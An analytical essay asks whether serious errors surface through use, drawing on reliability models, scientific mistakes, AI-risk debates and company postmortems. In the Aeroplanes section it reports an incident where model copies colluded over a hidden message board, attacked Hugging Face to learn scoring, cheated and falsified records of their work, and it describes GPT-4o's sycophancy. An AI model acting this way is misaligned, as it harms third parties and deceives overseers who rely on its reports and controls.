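# Do consequential errors reveal themselves through use?

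## What does it mean for an error to reveal itself through use?

Computer programs, scientific results and business analyses often contain undiscovered mistakes. People catch some by checking the work before relying on it, and others only when something goes wrong. A common view is that mistakes that survive years of use are mostly harmless, since a serious one would have caused trouble and been fixed by now. AI systems now produce a good deal of the code, research and analysis that people depend on, so it matters more than it used to how far that view is right.

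In an invented example, a town's waterworks runs its pumps with a program. One routine runs every night and calculates how much water to pump into the tank before morning. Another runs only when the mains power fails, and should start a diesel pump. The programmer made one mistake in each. The nightly routine uses litres where it needs gallons, and the emergency routine has the wrong address for the diesel pump. On the first morning, the tank holds about a quarter of the water it should, people complain, and the programmer fixes the mistake by evening. The wrong address has no effect for ten years. Then a storm cuts the power, the diesel pump stays off, and the town learns of the mistake when it has no water.

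### The terms

The litres and the wrong address are both *errors*, meaning mistakes in an output (a program, a result, an analysis), whether or not they have had any effect yet. A *failure* is an event in which an error makes something go wrong, such as the near-empty tank. An error's *trigger* is the condition that makes it cause a failure. For the wrong address the trigger is a power cut; for other errors it may be an unusual input, a heavy load or a certain date. The *trigger rate* is how often the trigger occurs per unit of use, which is once a night for the litres and perhaps once in ten years for the address. A *latent error* is present but unrecognised.

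The emergency routine is a *protective function*, a part that acts only when something else has gone wrong, like a backup, an alarm or an error handler. When such a part fails, its failure therefore comes on top of another one.

Now suppose that forty towns buy the same program, and each loses power about once in ten years, independently of the others. Together they will have about four power cuts a year, so the supplier will probably hear of the wrong address within months and can warn the other thirty-nine. But if the power cuts come from one regional storm every ten years, all forty towns discover the error on the same night, and selling the program to another hundred would not have revealed it sooner. A condition like the storm, which affects many systems at once, is a *shared trigger*.

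Frequent triggers don't guarantee discovery either. Suppose the program also contains a rounding mistake that makes its daily report put the chlorine dose five per cent below the true figure. The trigger occurs every day, but the report still looks fine. This is a *silent failure*, which produces a plausible result and no warning.

After ten good years, the towns would like to know the *residual risk*, which is the expected harm per unit of time from the errors still present. It depends on how often each remaining error's trigger occurs and how much harm follows. The number of remaining errors is therefore a poor guide to the risk, since one wrong pump address can add more risk than a hundred misspelt labels.

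### Five steps from error to repair

Between an error and its repair there are five steps, and use has to carry people through all of them.

1. The trigger occurs.
2. The failure is visible to somebody.
3. Somebody recognises it as an error, and doesn't put it down to bad luck, noise or their own slip.
4. Somebody traces the cause.
5. Somebody corrects it, in every copy that needs correcting.

The process can stop at any of these steps. With the chlorine error, it stops at the second, because nobody sees anything odd. An operator might see that the diesel pump did not start, but blame a flat battery and buy a new one. Or the supplier might find the wrong address and send out a repair that only thirty of the forty towns install. The *correction time* is the time from the first failure to a working repair in every place that needs it.

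Use reveals an error in time only if every step succeeds before serious harm occurs. If each of the five steps had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in time, given that the earlier ones had, all five would succeed in only about 59 per cent of cases (0.9^5). The 90 per cent is an invented figure, and for many everyday errors the true figure must be close to 100 per cent at every step. With the diesel pump, the trigger and the harm arrive together, so use cannot reveal the error in time, and even a perfect response afterwards can help only the next town.

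One way around this is to create the trigger on purpose. The waterworks could switch off the mains power on a calm day to see whether the diesel pump starts. Such a test is a form of use arranged for a safe moment, and it finds only errors whose triggers somebody thought of. People who say that errors eventually come out often have this testing in mind as well as ordinary use. The two should be treated separately, because success in finding errors through testing may have nothing to do with the passage of time.

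### Two things the claim can mean

"Errors that matter get noticed" can mean two things. If an error matters when it has already done visible harm, the claim is close to true by definition, because people have seen the harm and only need to connect it with the error. If an error matters when it would do serious harm under conditions that may arise, the claim is empirical, and it could hold for spreadsheets but fail for flood barriers. The evidence on software, medicine, science and infrastructure can test this second claim.

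An engineer who has run a program for ten years can truthfully report that its remaining errors have done no visible harm. This record is evidence about the conditions the program met in those years, and about other conditions only so far as they are similar. People can easily mistake it for an assurance that the errors would do no serious harm in conditions the program has yet to meet.

### Why the claim bears on AI risk

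Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with lasting goals of their own. Such a system would have a motive to behave well and hide its flaws while people can still switch it off. A system without lasting goals has no such motive, so its failures look correctable one at a time, like those of any other machine.

This reasoning affects what researchers choose to work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches very skilled people across most non-physical tasks. It sorts the dangers into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends, misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and structural risks arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The fourth is mistakes,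 where the system causes harm without knowing that it will. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

The paper then leaves mistakes out of its scope. It argues that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because "severe" is such a high bar. The argument doesn't rely on use alone, since the paper includes testing among the standard practices. Its remedies also include checking an AI system's actions before they take effect, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and releasing systems in stages. For severe risks, it warns, nobody can wait to observe the harm in the world before deciding how to address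 it.

Still, their grid example is a mistake that causes harm almost immediately. A latent error in code that an AI system wrote may cause harm years later, after that system is out of service. Whether standard engineering handles such delayed errors as well is an open question. The comparison with human mistakes also holds only if AI errors have similar triggers to human ones and AI output is checked about as much as human work.

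There is some evidence that plain mistakes deserve attention. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how far the errors of AI models are consistent and how far they are random. They put the same question to a model many times, usually thirty or more, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is inconsistent). On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Size had a mixed effect. Within one family of models, the larger ones became more consistent in their errors on easy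 questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. The paper predicts something like industrial accidents, with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal less likely.

The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not carry over to current ones, and the forecast is a long extrapolation from questions with known answers. But suppose the forecast is right. Random errors are in one way easier to catch, because a second attempt will often give a different result, which is a sign that something is wrong. This helps only while people keep making new attempts. Once they save a single attempt as a program and install it in forty waterworks, any error in it is the same in every copy and on every run.

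### "Because we'd notice"

Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, had made the case some years earlier for correcting errors as they arise. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him about why he was fairly optimistic. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed very roughly that there was a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no further effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large.

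His main reason was that AI would develop gradually. Systems would then fail in smaller ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers would learn from the smaller failures. He thought that even if the field of AI safety vanished and only conscientious AI researchers were left, "people will notice failures and correct them". He gave the example of fairness, where somebody noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly and a large body of research followed. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 per cent or perhaps more, though he said he hardly knew what such a world would look like.

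Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, raised the case of an AI system that pursues a goal different from ours and doesn't model people at all. Shah replied that such a system would not get far, because it would not account for human interference and people would simply turn it off. Robert Long, another interviewer, supplied the reason: "Because we'd notice." Shah did not dispute this, and it sums up his position.

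According to a note in the transcript, Shah was considering only AI systems that try to optimise for goals other than our own, and no other kinds of existential risk. He did not argue that people would also notice and correct plain mistakes, where no system is deceiving anyone. The restriction matters because a system pursuing a goal has to keep acting in the world, where people can see what it does. A wrong pump address may produce nothing for anyone to notice until the power goes out. Shah also mentioned a case outside the pattern, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems that do the work better, and lose control of the future without any deception.

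AI Impacts interviewed Shah and four other relatively optimistic researchers: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that all five expected progress without sudden jumps, and that the optimism often came from a belief that people would fix problems as they found them. Shah gave this as his main reason, and Gleave and Christiano also mentioned it. Christiano, who has elsewhere described a crisis in which many automated systems fail together, said that a common attitude in machine learning was to try many things, expect some problems and probably solve them. He thought the most important question between optimists and pessimists was probably how right that attitude is.

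The disagreement is partly about the later of the five steps. Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, expect developers to "hack around" a problem and redeploy the system. Developers would then see the failure and suppress the symptom without ever tracing the cause. Shah expected developers to do better, but could not say what caused the difference in intuitions. Gleave's view was in between. He thought AI researchers would try to solve safety problems, but he also thought they were drawn to flashy results and cared much less about reliability than aeronautical engineers, whose new aircraft still have accidents. Shah and Christiano both thought that evidence on how institutions have handled comparable problems could settle some of the disagreement.

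In 2026 Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a long interview to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, speaking only for himself. His view was broadly the same as before. "I do think we will see many of the problems in advance," he said, and people would then do something about them. The main difficulty, he said, is that AI systems at some point become strong enough to take over, and methods that people developed before that point have to work after it, even against a system that behaves well until it has the power to succeed.

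He described his team's planning in similar terms. The team assumes that AI progress will be roughly continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and labour, though perhaps not over calendar time, because AI could speed up its own development. It prepares for the problems it can foresee over a period of three months to five years. He said people should take stranger, more distant problems "as they come up".

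When the interviewer asked whether the good behaviour of current models reassured him, he said not particularly. The situations that had worried him, such as people trying to oversee a system whose arguments they can't follow, mostly haven't arisen yet, so success so far is weak evidence about them. Similarly, ten years of well-filled tanks at the waterworks are weak evidence about the diesel pump.

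### Aeroplanes or people

The comparison with aviation recurs in these discussions. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* lists "planes don't crash" among three observations that made Shah a little more optimistic. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker later made the comparison central to his case in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), a reply to *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* proposes pausing AI development once AI reaches a high level, using the AI systems of that time for research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), and only then continuing.

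Decker doubts that such a period of research would find anything deep. He writes that there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. An engine fails from metal fatigue, so regulators require engine inspections, which removes that cause of crashes. Nobody works on keeping flying saucers in the air, and if somebody invents one, engineers will test and patch it by the same methods. His argument is stronger than "wait for the crash" because he points out that engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations. He expects the most important work to be using AI systems to align other AI systems. *AI 2040* also relies on AI systems for research, so both plans are vulnerable to errors in that research.

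Scott Alexander answered on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the question "would this work on you?" He imagines Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons in Hell, who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker learns to behave. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beatings have solved every problem so far and they expect to deal with new ones as they arise. But the copies will obey only while the demons can punish them.

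As evidence that AI systems can have something like motives, Alexander describes a July 2026 incident reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was running many copies of an unreleased model on a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat, and several hundred joined an attack on the company Hugging Face to try to find out how the scoring worked. METR found 96 copies with falsified records of what they had done. Alexander observes that aeroplanes do not do this, and concludes that AI falls somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and that nobody knows where.

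This is a good reply to Decker on alignment, but it doesn't settle the case of plain mistakes, because it works only where the system wants something and has a reason to conceal it. Alexander guesses that Decker would answer that AI makes only "random uncorrelated errors", like a dropped punctuation mark in a demon's email, and he tries mainly to show that AI does more than this. He leaves open whether patching would be enough if it didn't. That depends largely on whether the errors stay uncorrelated. Errors that were random when an AI system made them become perfectly correlated once people copy the output, and a shared trigger can then expose them all at once.

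Alexander also reports that some of the agents had already found a way to communicate in June, a month before the attack. OpenAI noticed the odd traffic and shut it down but did not work out the cause, and in July the agents found a better way. Some of the exercises were also impossible to solve as designed, which was a plain human error, and the agents agreed to cheat when they realised this.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, which relies less on foreseeing each failure and more on society's ability to absorb it. Resilience still requires that people can see what has failed and have time to fix it.

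The opposing view is that use reveals errors with common triggers but not those that only rare conditions trigger, and these rare conditions tend to be the dangerous ones. If so, a long record without visible problems may coexist with latent errors that cause failures in an emergency, when people have the least time to correct them.

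## When do people who rely on an output find out that it is wrong?

There is a good argument that consequential errors reveal themselves through use. People who rely on a wrong result will probably find at some point that it conflicts with something else they know. More important results have more users, including rivals who would be glad to refute them. Errors that are triggered often are also found first, and IBM's data on failure rates in its own software suggest that a small share of errors caused most of the failures. The errors that remain should then be ones that hardly affect anyone's work. Three scientific errors with well-documented dates give an idea of how well this process works and how long it takes.

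### Neutrinos that arrived too early

On 23 September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment, at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, announced that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock. OPERA had timed a beam of them over the 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN reported that over 15,000 neutrinos seemed to have beaten light by about 20 parts per million. The team had spent months looking for a fault in its instruments and found none, so it asked other physicists to look for one.

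Hardly anyone relied on the result. CERN asked for independent measurements before anybody drew conclusions, because the finding contradicted relativity and many earlier tests. Physicists knew roughly what the answer should be, so they suspected an error from the first day.

The OPERA team needed five months to find the error. In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles and got the same answer. This ruled out one possible mistake, but the new test used the same faulty clock. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues explain the fault in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (2011, later corrected). An 8.3 km optical fibre carried a time signal from the surface to the detector. The fibre was not properly connected, so less light got through and the electronics at the far end took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each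 pulse. Because this made the underground clock run late, every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had travelled at the speed of light. By 8 June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed that the neutrinos travelled at that speed.

The researchers dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that pass through OPERA and then through another detector 160 metres away. The recorded time between the two had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, so the error had been there for three years before the announcement. OPERA's main task in those years was to look for neutrinos changing from one type to another, and apparently nobody doing that work had reason to suspect the clock.

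The team also found that an oscillator ran slightly fast, which made neutrinos seem late by up to 74 nanoseconds and offset part of the first error. If the two errors had cancelled completely, the measured speed would have been correct, and nobody would have had much reason to measure the fibre again.

### Proteins in mirror image

Geoffrey Chang's error lasted longer because his wrong answer looked reasonable. In September 2001 Chang, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, published the first structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves molecules across the cell membrane. Related proteins contribute to resistance against antibiotics and cancer drugs, so the structure attracted wide interest. Chang's group published four more papers by 2005, on MsbA and on a second transporter called EmrE. According to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, other papers had cited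 the five 729 times by the time of the retractions.

The structures were wrong because a program written by Chang's laboratory swapped two sets of values when it converted the X-ray measurements. The swap reversed the sign of the difference between them. That sign distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image, so the group built its models into a mirror-image map.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, tested how easily a reversed sign could escape notice. He deliberately reversed the sign in two sound data sets from other proteins and ran the standard software. The usual quality statistics barely changed. With high-resolution data, a crystallographer could hardly miss that the map was a mirror image of the correct one, but at the coarse resolution of Chang's 2001 paper, it was very difficult to see which way the protein's spirals turned.

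There were warning signs. The first model fitted the data poorly, but the group put this down to disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the model at once, which improved the score. The failure was visible, but nobody in the group recognised it as an error, which is the third of the five steps from error to repair. Outside the group, Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his own group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Korkhov and Tate (2009) point out in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* that Chang's structures of EmrE were also completely different from one that other researchers had obtained with an electron microscope in 2003.

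In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher proved the error by publishing a much sharper structure of a related protein. It had taken five years to expose. Chang then traced the discrepancy to his program and retracted three of the papers that December and the other two later.

Seven hundred citations had not exposed the error in Chang's structures, presumably because most people who cite a structure don't test it. Those who used the structures could get wrong results without knowing why. Chang apologised to them, and Jeffrey writes that the structures had affected research in other laboratories.

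### A student's term paper

In May 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that growth in twenty advanced economies since 1946 averaged −0.1 per cent a year when public debt was above 90 per cent of GDP, and about 3 or 4 per cent when it was lower. Politicians relied on this finding. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) note in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that it was the only evidence on debt and growth in US congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed. George Osborne, the British chancellor, and Olli Rehn of the European Commission also cited it often.

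Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result for a term paper. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes a Reuters account of what followed. Herndon expected to reproduce the published figures and then argue about what they meant, but he couldn't reproduce them. Robert Pollin, one of his teachers, at first assumed Herndon must be wrong and pressed him for about a month before believing him. The data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website did not specify which series, years and methods they had used. On 4 April 2013 they sent Herndon and his teachers the working spreadsheet, and the three posted their critique eleven days later.

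One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. It left out the first five countries alphabetically, including Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt. After correcting this error and making other changes, Herndon and colleagues put average growth at 2.2 per cent when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP.

By the critics' own breakdown, the formula error accounts for only about 0.3 of a percentage point of the gap, although the World Economic Forum's guide attributes the negative growth figure to "a basic Excel error". Most of the gap arises because Reinhart and Rogoff left out some post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand and gave every country the same weight. As a result, New Zealand's one remaining year, a very bad 1951, counted as much as nineteen years in Britain. The critics consider both choices mistaken, though they concede there might be a case for giving each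 of Britain's nineteen years somewhat less weight than New Zealand's one.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error within a day. They thanked the critics in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* (Institute for New Economic Thinking) but denied that the error significantly affected their central message. On 5 May, *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) set out the correction step by step. The choices that mattered more remained in dispute even after everybody had agreed about the clerical mistake.

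Relying on the result did not directly reveal the error. A chancellor who cuts spending because of the 90 per cent figure sees how his economy grows, but not how it would have grown otherwise, and nothing in the outcome would point him to row 44. But reliance on the result made the paper famous, which is probably why a student thought it worth reproducing.

### Do prominent errors come out sooner?

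Prominent papers may have their errors exposed more often than obscure ones, and retraction figures seem to fit this. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall reported in 2011 that journals whose papers attract more citations also retract a larger share of them. In *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics*, Nagella and Madhugiri (2020) also mention this correlation, but say that most clinical specialties had no conclusive data. They set out to collect it for anaesthesia and neurosurgery.

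The difficulty is in explaining the correlation. Roughly speaking,

retraction rate = share of papers with a serious error × chance that an error leads to retraction

Suppose that a famous journal retracts four papers in 10,000 and an obscure one retracts one in 10,000. The two might publish errors at the same rate, with readers of the famous journal four times as likely to expose them. Or the famous journal might publish errors at four times the rate, perhaps because it prefers surprising results and authors compete harder to supply them. Only the first explanation supports the view that consequential errors reveal themselves through use. Retraction counts can't distinguish the two explanations, so somebody would have to recheck random papers from both journals with equal effort.

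The average time to retraction has a similar problem as a measure of how quickly errors are found. It covers only retracted papers, so errors that nobody has found yet don't lengthen it.

Low retraction rates are also hard to interpret. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* counted 292 retractions from 2014 to 2024, about 0.04 per cent of papers in the specialty. It would be surprising if only one urology paper in 2,500 contained a serious error, so most errors probably don't lead to retraction. Many retractions are for fraud, and *Retractions in the research literature* says that far less is known about those for honest mistakes. An honest mistake may also lead to a correction rather than a retraction. Of the three cases above, only Chang's would appear in a count of retractions.

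### Two AI companies

Consequential errors should reveal themselves through use more readily in AI services than in economics, since millions of people try each change within days. Two incidents from 2025 are useful because the companies published their own accounts of them.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring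 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, but no test measured sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company overruled them because the other results were favourable. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. People tend to like flattery, so asking them whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

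OpenAI could remove the error without understanding it because it still had the old version to go back to. Four days after the rollback began, its explanation was still an "early assessment" that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined badly.

Anthropic took longer with three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when the company started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The answers got worse without being obviously broken. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how it spread requests across servers increased the number going to the wrong ones, which reached 16 per cent of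 Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, thirty days after the fault began, but it didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

The second fault was easier to see because it put stray Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions. It began on 25 August, and Anthropic reversed the responsible change eight days later, on 2 September. That was about four times as fast as the repair of the first fault, but visibility may not explain all of the difference, because rising complaints had already led the company to open an investigation by late August.

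The third fault dated back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate error that the workaround had been hiding in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The error appeared only under certain conditions, and it came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

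Anthropic's tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

### What made discovery quick

| Error | Takes effect | Exposed or repaired | Interval | What gave it away |
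|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA's fibre | August 2008 | February 2012 | 3½ years (5 months after the announcement) | an impossible speed |
| Chang's program | September 2001 | September 2006 | 5 years | another group's structure |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's formula | May 2010 | April 2013 | 3 years | a failed attempt to reproduce the result |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | users' reports |
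| Claude's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days | a rise in complaints |
| Claude's stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days | foreign letters in English text |

The table includes only errors that people eventually found through use, so it can't show what share of errors they find. It is more useful for asking why some errors took days to find and others took years.

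A simple model helps with this. Suppose that *N* copies of an output are in use, and that each meets the trigger *λ* times a year, independently of the others. Each failure has a chance *q* of leading somebody to recognise the error. On average, discovery then takes

1 / (*Nλq*) years

and 1/*q* failures happen up to and including the one that leads to discovery. If tracing and repair take another *r* years while people keep using the output, there will be about *Nλr* further failures. With harm *h* from each failure,

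expected harm = *h* × (1/*q* + *Nλr*)

The forty towns in the waterworks example have about four power cuts a year between them. If half of the resulting pump failures lead somebody to the wrong address, discovery takes six months on average. With four hundred towns it takes about eighteen days. But in both cases an average of two towns lose their water before the error is found, because that average, 1/*q*, doesn't depend on the number of towns. Wider use brings discovery sooner without reducing the number of failures before it, and it adds failures during the repair.

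Quick discovery requires frequent triggers, but they aren't sufficient. Chang's wrong structures and the mistaken program were in use for five years, and the error stayed hidden because *q* was very low.

*q* is higher when the failure is visible, like Thai letters in an English answer, and when people can check the right answer in a way that is independent of the error. For OPERA, relativity provided the first such check and ICARUS the second. OPERA's own repetition in November did not help because it was not independent of the error. Chang's later papers had the same weakness, because his group used the same program again and interpreted new data based on the old structures.

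A fourth condition is that people who notice a problem have a way to reach someone who can fix it, which affects both *q* and *r*. Higgins had doubts from the start but could not prove them, and Herndon needed the spreadsheet. Anthropic had many complaints but no good way to connect them with particular changes.

The last condition is that people can undo the harm, which keeps *h* small. Being able to undo harm doesn't speed up discovery, but quick discovery helps much less without it. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, which is easier than reversing three years of budget debates, but it could not take back advice that people had already acted on.

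### Releasing in stages

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing its systems in stages and learning from how people use each one. In its account of the GPT-4o update, the company wrote that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users", referring to subtle matters such as tone and style. It said that it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about. This division fits the model above, since learning from failures is acceptable only when each failure does little harm.

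Starting with a small group keeps *N* low while errors are still unknown, so fewer failures occur during a repair, but it doesn't raise *q*. The GPT-4o update had passed such a stage because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers. OpenAI then considered adding a trial in which volunteers would comment on the model directly, and promised to let expert testers' doubts block a release. Both changes should raise *q* for errors of this kind.

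Small groups are also unlikely to find rare triggers. If a trigger occurs once in a thousand years of individual use, a thousand people trying a system for two weeks have only about a 4 per cent chance of meeting it. A larger group would have a better chance, but group size doesn't help with a shared trigger, which the trial will miss unless it occurs during those two weeks.

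## How much risk remains after long use without trouble?

Errors with rare triggers can survive many years of use, but they cause few failures. A simple model shows how much risk they leave.

### The failure rate falls

Let *N* now be the number of errors in a program (no longer the number of copies), *r* the trigger rate of one error, and *h* the harm from each failure it causes. Assume for now that somebody notices each error's first failure and repairs the error immediately.

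An error with a trigger rate of 0.001 a day has about a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through any one day without a failure. Its chance of getting through *t* days is about 0.999^*t*, which is very close to exp(−0.001*t*). In general, an error has a chance exp(−*rt*) of still being in the program after use *t*, and while it is there it does *r* × *h* of harm a day on average. Adding up all the errors gives

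residual risk = sum of *r* × *h* × exp(−*rt*)

If every failure does one unit of harm, this sum is simply the program's failure rate. Errors with frequent triggers then add little to it, because somebody has almost certainly removed them, and errors with very rare triggers add little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst case is in between. The slope of *r* × exp(−*rt*) as *r* changes is (1 − *rt*) × exp(−*rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. At that point the error contributes 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718, and no error can contribute more. So for the whole program

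failure rate after use *t* ≤ *N*/(*et*)

This bound comes from Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They call it surprising, because it gives a long-term prediction without anybody having to know the trigger rates or extrapolate from past failures. An estimate of the number of errors is enough. A program that starts with 100 errors will fail at most about 0.37 times a year after a century of use, and a tenth as often after a millennium. (A century of use can be a hundred machines running for one year.)

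At the waterworks, the error that matters most after ten years is one whose trigger occurs about once in ten years. The wrong pump address is such an error, and it had a 37 per cent chance of going unnoticed that long.

A program reaches the bound only if all its errors have a trigger rate of 1/*t*. Real errors have different trigger rates, so the true failure rate is usually lower. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the trigger rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. They also compared the bound with the records of several real systems. In one type of telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the bound required. At some points after long use, it was shorter than expected. They connect this with the installation of exchanges at new sites, where different settings or habits may have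 triggered errors for the first time.

### The harm may not fall with it

Suppose a program has three errors, whose triggers occur on average every 10 days, every 1,000 days and every 100,000 days (about 274 years). If each failure does one unit of harm, the expected harm starts at 0.101 units a day. After 1,000 days it has fallen to 0.00038, so use has removed 99.6 per cent of both the failures and the harm.

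Suppose instead that the failures cost 1, 100 and 10,000.

| Trigger rate (per day) | Cost of a failure | Chance the error remains after 1,000 days | Expected harm per day at the start | Expected harm per day after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | almost 0 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 37% | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| All three | | | 0.3 | 0.136 |

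The failure rate still falls by 99.6 per cent, because it doesn't depend on how much harm each error does. But the expected harm falls only from 0.3 to about 0.136 a day, and most of the remaining harm comes from the rarest error. Another 9,000 days of use would reduce it only to about 0.09 a day. The program's users would probably see no failures in most of those years, and they would have good reason to call it reliable.

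In this example, the harm from a failure rises exactly as fast as the trigger rate falls. This is the borderline case, in which an error can be so rare that use hardly reduces its expected harm. If harm rises more slowly, long use still helps, though less than the failure rate suggests. For instance, if an error with a trigger 100 times as rare does ten times the harm, a hundredfold increase in use cuts the maximum expected harm from any one error by a factor of ten. If harm rises faster, the rarest errors carry most of the risk from the start, and ordinary use barely reduces it.

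Supporters of the two views of latent errors can therefore agree on the whole calculation and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about whether rarely triggered errors tend to cause great harm. We can expect that some do, since protective functions act rarely and matter a great deal when they act, but the model doesn't show how common this is.

### Nine IBM products

The model also depends on trigger rates differing widely, and there are good data on this. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published an analysis of several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, with the errors grouped by how long a user would run the product, on average, before meeting each one. About a third of the errors were in the rarest class, where each would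 cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use. Only 0.4 per cent were in the most frequent class, where each would cause one about every 19 months. The proportions were nearly the same for all nine products.

The two classes of error that caused failures least often accounted for 61.6 per cent of the repairs but only 2.9 per cent of the failures a typical user would see. The two classes that caused failures most often accounted for 1.4 per cent of the repairs and 53.7 per cent of the failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairing errors before they cause trouble came from fixing a small number that cause frequent failures, which users tend to find early in a product's life.

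It is easy to put his figures into the model. Imagine a program with 1,000 errors in the same proportions as IBM's.

| Combined use | Errors remaining | Failures a year on one machine | Bishop and Bloomfield's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 8.4 | none |
| 100 years | 809 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 years | 449 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 years | 46 | 0.009 | 0.037 |

A hundred years of use removes only a fifth of the errors but 88 per cent of the failures. People who believe that programs remain full of latent errors can cite the first figure, and people who believe that use reveals the errors that matter can cite the second.

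Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest that trigger rates differ so much because of the branching structure of programs. A given piece of code runs only if a series of decisions all lead to it, so how often it runs is a product of many probabilities. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The values themselves can range over many powers of ten.

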